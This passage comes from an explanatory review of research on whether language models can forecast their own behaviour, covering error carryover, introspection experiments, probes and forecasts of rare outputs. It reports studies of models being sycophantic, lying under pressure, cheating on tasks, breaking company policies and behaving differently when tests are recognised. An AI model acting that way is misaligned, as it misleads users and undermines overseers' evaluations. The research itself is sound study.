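A model may also carry an old error forward without making any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records and number each one without reasoning first. The model made no numbering errors in the 8,000 steps of the basic test. Serval then raised one of the model's earlier numbers by ten, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

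Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have counted nearly all the wrongly numbered steps as correct, because the model kept adding one to its last number. The model used that number as evidence of how many records it had processed. This works well when the last number is right, but the model had no separate tally to check it against.

Models can copy actions as well as numbers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models that call software tools tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. After two failures of the same call, the effect grew by 3.33 nats, a factor of about 28. An error message that quoted the failed call made repetition about twice as likely as one that did not. Each failure is evidence that the model should try something else, but it also adds another example of the same call to the text the model is continuing.

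How strongly a model tends to repeat its earlier behaviour depends on the behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) keeps the question fixed and varies what the model did just before it. Llama-3.1-Instruct tended to repeat what it had just done, more so for refusing requests and flattering the user than for inventing facts. One past refusal therefore predicts the next reply better than one invented fact does.

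### Tests on newer models

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task gradually, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final reply again. This is a broader change than planting errors at a chosen rate, as Sinha and colleagues did, so it does not repeat their experiment.

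Removing the earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. Four of the models improved, while the fifth, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the removal turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because identical reruns did not always agree. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits of single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

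In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original replies with filler of the same length worked as well as replacing them with a single word, so shortening the text does not explain the improvement. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly finds that models often respond about as well to real users without their own earlier replies, and that removing those replies can restore some of the accuracy lost in multi-turn mathematics. So for many tasks a model's earlier replies add little information about the problem, though in programming they often contain work the model needs.

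These experiments bear on the running example because the ten remembered runs may make the model more likely to ask a clarifying question if they are part of its input next week. In that case, the outside predictor's estimate of 0.30 would be too low if its 1,000 copies had no such memories. Under the earlier test of admissibility, the model could not use its ten runs and still adopt 0.30. The predictor would have to show the copies the same ten runs and count again how many ask a clarifying question.

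### Why old records become unreliable

A record of past outputs describes the system that produced them, and retraining changes that system. After one retraining, the Decision Transformer's earlier average score of 0.71 underestimated its new average by 0.11. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat every retrained model as a new one that needs fresh measurement. They tested eight models on multi-turn tasks, with and without the reasoning each model had written in earlier turns. Deleting the reasoning lowered one model's success rate by 51.3 percentage points and raised another's by 3.9, and model size did not predict the effect. Because they compared different models, their results show how widely models vary, but not how much a single update changes one.

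The same figures show why records of a model can mislead even if the model has not changed. Some companies that offer access to language models automatically remove earlier reasoning, and services that pass a conversation from one company's model to another's commonly do too. A log of only questions and answers does not show whether the model could read its earlier reasoning, which for some models makes a large difference to what they do next.

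Prompts may also change in ways that look unimportant. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, every model did worse when the user revealed a task over several messages instead of in one. The average drop in score ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop. Predictions based on single-message tasks would therefore be too high for conversations, and subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not correct them.

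A log can also give the wrong rate if it is more likely to keep some kinds of run than others. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, half of the random players start with a heart, but two thirds of the winners do, so a log that contains only wins would give the wrong rate for random players. The gap in the running example could arise in the same way. Suppose the model asks a clarifying question in 30% of runs, and its memory saves every run that contains a question but only 18% of the others. About 70% of the saved runs will then contain one. Collecting more runs this way would make the model more confident of the wrong number. To correct the estimate, it would have to know how likely each kind of run was to be saved.

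Behaviour in a test can also differ from behaviour in use. In Serval's basic test, the model numbered 8,000 records without an error. By Laplace's rule, the chance of an error on the next record would be about 1 in 8,000. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering failed in all 20 runs on each of two machines. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong number. A test record can therefore mislead even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

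A model that can recognise a test should keep separate counts of its past outputs for runs that look like tests and runs that look like real conversations. Suppose it asks a clarifying question in 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If three quarters of the runs in its log looked like tests, it will have asked one in 50% of all logged runs, which is not the right rate for either kind.

### How people use their own record

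People also have to decide how much weight to give their past behaviour. *Self-Prediction* (Osberg and Shrauger, 1986) reports four studies of how people forecast their own behaviour. The first sorted the information that people reported using into five categories. The next two compared these categories with the accuracy of the forecasts, and found that forecasts were more accurate when people attended to their dispositions and their personal base rate, which is how often they had done the same thing before. For the marathon runner, this is the 30% of past exercise resolutions that were kept.

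Many people give too little weight to their past behaviour when they predict what they will do. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* reports that people's forecasts of their own behaviour correlate with what happens as well as their peers' forecasts do, but that the peers are less overoptimistic. The explanation in the paper's full title is that people weigh their aspirations against their past achievements differently from the way others do. *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a forum post that summarises such research, suggests asking a friend for a forecast.

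If two predictors' forecasts correlate equally with the results, both can tell equally well when success is more likely. Suppose someone's real chances of finishing three projects on time are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If she forecasts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, she ranks the projects perfectly, but her expected Brier score on each is 0.04 worse than if she had given the real chances. A record of her earlier forecasts and their results would show her how much to subtract from each new forecast, in this case 0.2.

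## Do language models predict themselves better than outsiders can?

Whether a model should defer to an outside predictor depends on which of them is better informed. Researchers can test this by asking the model and an outsider to forecast the same output, then running the model and comparing both forecasts with the result. Models have beaten outsiders in some of these experiments, mostly at predicting an answer to a single prompt. Outsiders have done as well or better at predicting how often a model does something across many situations.

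### Predicting a property of one's own answer

The usual design comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. A researcher takes a prompt and asks a model about some property of the response it would give, such as the response's second letter. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run model 1 on many prompts and record the property of each response.
2. Train model 1 on 30,000 of these records, so that it learns to answer questions about its own responses.
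3. Train model 2 on the same records of model 1's behaviour.
4. Ask both models about model 1's responses to new kinds of prompt.

Model 2 has learned from all the information about model 1 in the records. If model 1 still predicts itself better, it seems to have information about itself that the records don't contain. Researchers call this privileged access.

| | Llama 3 70B's responses | GPT-4o's responses |
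|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Llama 3 70B | 48.5% correct | 36.6% correct |
| Predicted by GPT-4o | 31.8% correct | 49.4% correct |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by 16.7 and 12.8 percentage points. GPT-4o being the better forecaster would not explain this, because it would then have been more accurate in both columns. Models' probabilities for their own responses were also better calibrated, meaning closer to how often each response occurred. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, whereas a model that had only memorised its old records would have kept describing its old behaviour.

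The method failed for longer responses and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. One explanation is that the models predict their answers by simulating them. A model asked for the second letter of its answer might internally work out the word, then read off the letter. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with this. It would explain why models predict short answers better than long ones, since a long reply takes many steps to produce and each step depends on the last.

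Simulation is also a poor way to estimate a probability. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 30% of its replies to some prompt. If it simulated one reply, then forecast 100% if that reply contained a question and 0% if it didn't, it would be wrong 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Its expected Brier score would be 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get by always forecasting 30%.

### What an outsider could learn for the same effort

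If a model predicts its answer to a prompt by simulating that answer, anyone who can send it the prompt can learn the answer with about the same effort. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a man who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone else can read the thermometer too.

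Song and colleagues asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the real temperature. In a second test, models judged sentences that they or other models had written at clearly high or low temperatures. They did no better than chance and had no advantage on their own sentences.

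Temperature is unusually hard for a model to identify. The sampler applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has no direct record of the setting. A model's failure to identify its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can predict what it will say.

Another objection is that a model may predict its own output well because no other predictor in the experiment is as similar to it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language. They compared each model's answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which reviews this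 research, likewise attributes the advantage of same-model reports largely to similarity.

Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o came from different companies and had different training data, so their dissimilarity could account for both gaps in the table. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. He attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and does not think it shows that the model is aware of how it processes information. On either account, a model has an advantage over an unrelated outsider, but a copy or a closely related model would have much the same advantage.

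### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without training any model to predict itself. Each model had to name a coming word, predict its choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its responses, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so that task barely distinguishes them. Scores for naming a coming word ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

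Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). However, the comparison used an average over other models, so it does not show that a model beats the best available outsider, or one that has studied records of the model's behaviour.

The dilemma task compared three sets of probabilities from GPT 5.2: its answers after a long chain of reasoning, its immediate answers, and its immediate predictions of what it would decide after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were. For example, suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning and 50% of the time without it, but predicts 70%. Naphade and colleagues measured such gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two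 options is

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With p = 0.8, the divergence is 0.03 for q = 0.7 and 0.19 for q = 0.5.

This part of the experiment had no outsider for comparison, so the model may have used general knowledge of what careful reasoners conclude. An analysis of Qwen3-32B is compatible with that explanation. When the researchers asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. Copying that attention pattern into a run where the model answered directly accounted for 23.9% of the change in its answer. The request may therefore improve the prediction partly by making the model attend to more of the dilemma.

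Naphade and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can produce self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with a randomly assigned label as the first or second word. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting these labels when asked what its first or second word would be, although the training had included no such questions. They restricted its outputs to the 50 labels, so it may simply have repeated the label it had learned to associate with the question.

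### When the prompt gives the answer away

A model can often predict its response from the prompt without any special self-knowledge. For example, anyone can guess how it will answer a question about the capital of France. To measure how much can be predicted from the prompt alone, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used a very simple outside predictor called a linear probe, a small classifier that makes its prediction from a weighted sum of numbers. Those numbers represented the input words before the model had processed them in context.

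Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predict labels based on their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In one experiment, researchers had sorted sentences about everyday behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Linear probes that saw only the input did as well as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, or better, so success at this task need not reflect knowledge of internal states. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

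Another experiment used prompts that contradicted facts a model had learned, such as a text in which Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three groups a measure of its internal conflict would fall into. A probe given only the words "France" and "Rome" got 57% of the cases right for one such measure in Gemma 3 27B, while the model got 48%. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 50% and 46%.

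These tasks concern activations, so their results don't contradict the finding that models can predict their own next words. But the same control matters for outputs, because a correct self-prediction is no evidence of privileged access if a probe that has never observed the model can predict the model's answer from the prompt.

### Training a model to predict itself

Developers can also try to improve self-prediction. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, they inserted a misleading statement into a simple mathematics problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

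Another task closely resembles the running example, because the model has to predict how often its output will have some feature. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 0.92 probability that its solution to a programming problem would use one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of five solutions did. If 0.92 had been right, one or fewer would have done so about once in 5,000 sets of five. The model had even noted that another approach was possible, but it considered that approach rare. (The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.)

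A high score can be misleading if the behaviour hardly varies. A model whose answer changes after 5% of edits will be right 95% of the time if it always predicts no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill as the improvement over a simple rule based only on the overall pattern of the model's behaviour. On this measure, current models have some skill but are far from perfect.

Reinforcement learning on self-prediction questions from about 100 other datasets raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The gains did not consistently depend on a model predicting itself. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction when the researchers compared them with each other. General ability and knowledge of common patterns seem to matter at least as much as being the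 model in question.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder and colleagues' comparison more closely. It trains Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how a model would respond to changed prompts. Each is trained once on claims about itself and once on claims about the other. After this training, each model predicts the other as well as the other predicts itself. These models are much smaller than Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o, so the experiment leaves open whether large models would still have an advantage in predicting themselves on this task.

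*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a contrary result. A predictor model tries to predict a target model's behavior using an explanation written either by the target or by a model from another family that sees only the target's inputs and outputs. The target's own explanations help more, even when the other explainer is more capable. Some of this advantage may come from access to the target's written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models also have the advantage without writing out their reasoning first. A model may therefore have useful evidence about itself even if another system predicts its behavior more accurately.

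### Predicting a model from other models' behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-prediction on behaviour that developers would want to know about, such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policies. It used nine evaluations and 12 model configurations from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned correct answers on various subjects after a user objected. The model had to predict this rate for each subject.

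They scored the forecasts by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no such relationship. These are averages over all the evaluations and models:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
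| Claude Sonnet 4's prediction, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The best forecast of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the other models, with no input from the model itself. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pressure on any subject. Its forecast was therefore the same for every subject, whereas the other models' average behaviour had a correlation of 0.37 with its actual rates of giving in.

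Claude Sonnet 4 had no more evidence than the models whose records it read, so its higher score reflects better judgment of the evidence, which Hall distinguished from having more of it. The difference of 0.04 between questions about the model and questions about AI agents in general is too small to show that general questions are better, but the models gained nothing detectable from answering about themselves. Their predictions correlated only slightly better with their own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

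On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they had the exact questions. Like people, the models predicted themselves better when they could consult their own records, but an outsider made better use of those records.

Other models are a useful guide only where models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own by comparing r, the correlation with other models' behaviour, with c, the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow:

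model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, this share is 0.56. It ranged from about 0.04, for predicting which academic subjects a model finds hard, to about 0.97, for evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies. In one of the policy evaluations, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's, so it was useless as a forecast. Self-prediction was also poor, with a correlation of 0.11, even when the target was given the exact questions.

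Self-prediction added a little information. After allowing for other models' behaviour, the model's own forecast from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what it did (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This information need not be about the model itself, since the model may only have noticed something in the questions. More capable models did not clearly predict themselves better, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

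### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what the model has to predict. When a model answers a single prompt, its network computes the beginning of that answer from the prompt, and training may teach it to report a property of what it computes. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents a rate across hundreds of prompts, because such a rate results only from how the weights respond to each prompt. The model can state a rate that it learned in training, but it can't get the rate from the computation it is performing. The running example is this harder kind of prediction unless the model can see next week's task.

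The comparison also depends on whether the predictors are trained. Binder and colleagues trained both the model and the outsider, so the outsider had a fair chance to learn how the model tends to respond. Naphade and colleagues trained neither. An outsider that has never seen a model's responses may do worse because it lacks information that would have been easy to supply. Without training, the model may also have useful information about itself that it has not learned to report.

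The result depends most on which outsider the model is compared with. An unrelated language model is easier to beat than a near-identical one, and a small probe may beat both when the prompt already contains the answer. Other models' measured behaviour is a strong guide to the weaknesses models share but a poor guide to one model's quirks. A claim that a model predicts itself better than outsiders is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the outsiders were and what they could see.

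### Reports about internal states

Lindsey tests a different kind of self-knowledge by adding a pattern that represents a concept to a Claude model's activations and asking whether the model notices anything unusual. The prompt contains no sign of the change, so a model that reports it correctly cannot have inferred it from the text. According to Singh and colleagues, the models detected these changes with "nontrivial accuracy". Unlike in the output experiments, the experimenter knows the true internal state and can check that changing it changes the report.

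It is less clear exactly what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models still often reported an internal change, even after instructions that explained the difference. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold could detect many changes without any further knowledge of the system.

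*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reports about its own activations with an outsider's. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. In the setting where the model did best, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a linear probe that read the activations. They had trained the probe on 288 labelled examples but gave the model none in its prompt. When they made the change at a later layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

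The information was available long before the model could report it. Early in training, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at the task without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

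A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a text is in French. A model could recognise the French and correctly report that the neuron is active, without using the neuron's activity. Tang and colleagues trained models on cases where they had changed a neuron's activity directly. This removed the correlation between text and activity, and made reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

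No model in these experiments had to forecast a reply. A model can notice a change in its current activations without knowing how often it will ask clarifying questions next week, and it could forecast that rate well from its logs without noticing anything about its activations. Lindsey distinguishes self-modelling, in which a model predicts its outputs, from introspection on internal states.

### Running the model and forecasting rare outputs

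An outsider who can run the model can count its outputs instead of asking it for a forecast, but the prompts must match the situation being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios similar to those in each evaluation, then measured how the target model behaved in them. These measurements had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations. The correlation was 0.11 when the model writing the scenarios was given the exact questions.

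Counting also works badly for very rare outputs. If a model fails once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the failure about 99% of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces the output, even if the output never appears. They then estimate the highest probability they expect to find in a larger set of queries.

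Let p be the probability that a query produces the unwanted output. The method gives each query a score of

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In the following example, suppose the highest probability is typically 0.001 in 100 queries and 0.01 in 1,000:

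| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so the last two rows follow from the first two. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would expect the worst query out of 100,000 to succeed about 13% of the time.

Many low risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the output, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

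The tests used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

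Most of these tests used the probability of one particular text, which a computer can calculate without generating many replies. Real answers can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the replies that contained a key term. The resulting forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have a probability above 0.5 of producing the term 75% of the time.

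The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. This may not hold, because people trying to break a model may change their approach after each failure, and users may find new uses for it. The experiments also extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a popular model can receive billions of queries. Because each forecast depends on only ten scores, it can vary considerably from one test set to another.

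### Reading the activations

An outsider with access to a model's internals may be able to predict its output without running it to the end. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes on the activations a model produces while reading a prompt, before it writes anything. The probes predict properties of the output, such as whether it will follow a required format. The paper then calibrates the probes' confidence on cases with known results. Despite the title, the predictor is a classifier separate from the model.

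A probe can also estimate a probability rather than give a yes-or-no answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses activations to predict how likely a reasoning model is to behave in a certain way later in its output. In all the settings studied, the probe's average error is much smaller than the error from always predicting the average rate. The probe can also show whether a particular reasoning step has made the behaviour more or less likely. If the model in the running example asks questions 30% of the time overall, such a probe might show which tasks will lead it to ask one.

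A probe that reads a half-finished reply may reveal how that reply will end, which is different from knowing how often the model would reach that ending if it started again. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) draws this distinction and trains predictors of behavior over repeated runs, including how consistent a model's answers will be. Estimates over many runs are better for deciding whether to release a model, but the decision to stop a particular run is better based on an estimate for that run.

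*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts a model's activations while it writes its answer, using only its activations on the prompt. Detectors trained to recognise behaviour from real answers can then be applied to the forecast. The forecasts retain some information about behaviours such as deception, and they improve with more training prompts, up to the largest number tested. How the forecasting methods compare depends on the behaviour.

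A model's activations contain only as much information about its future output as it has already computed. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes found signs of a coming rhyme at the end of the previous line of a poem. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe found no comparable sign of words further ahead. An outsider who reads a model's activations may therefore predict a poem with a fixed rhyme scheme well but a long, open-ended reply badly. Running the model is the safer way to predict such a reply.

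### Training can change the behaviour

Developers could try to close the gap by training a model on a record of its own behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four models. The models became better at the kind of self-prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Training on one kind of behaviour did not broadly improve predictions of other kinds.

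If developers train a model to report that it asks clarifying questions in 30% of runs, and the training raises the real rate to 40%, the report is wrong as soon as training ends. The developers then have to measure the rate and retrain the model repeatedly, as with other predictions that affect their own accuracy.

The size of the change depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues recorded most of their models' behaviour once, before training. Updating the records during training made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that the models' behaviour changed little. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Vickram Premakumar and colleagues trained image and text classifiers to predict their own internal activations as an additional task, and the networks became simpler by their measures. They suggest that a network can make its activations easier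 to predict by simplifying itself, so better self-prediction may come partly from a change in the network rather than from better knowledge of the original one.
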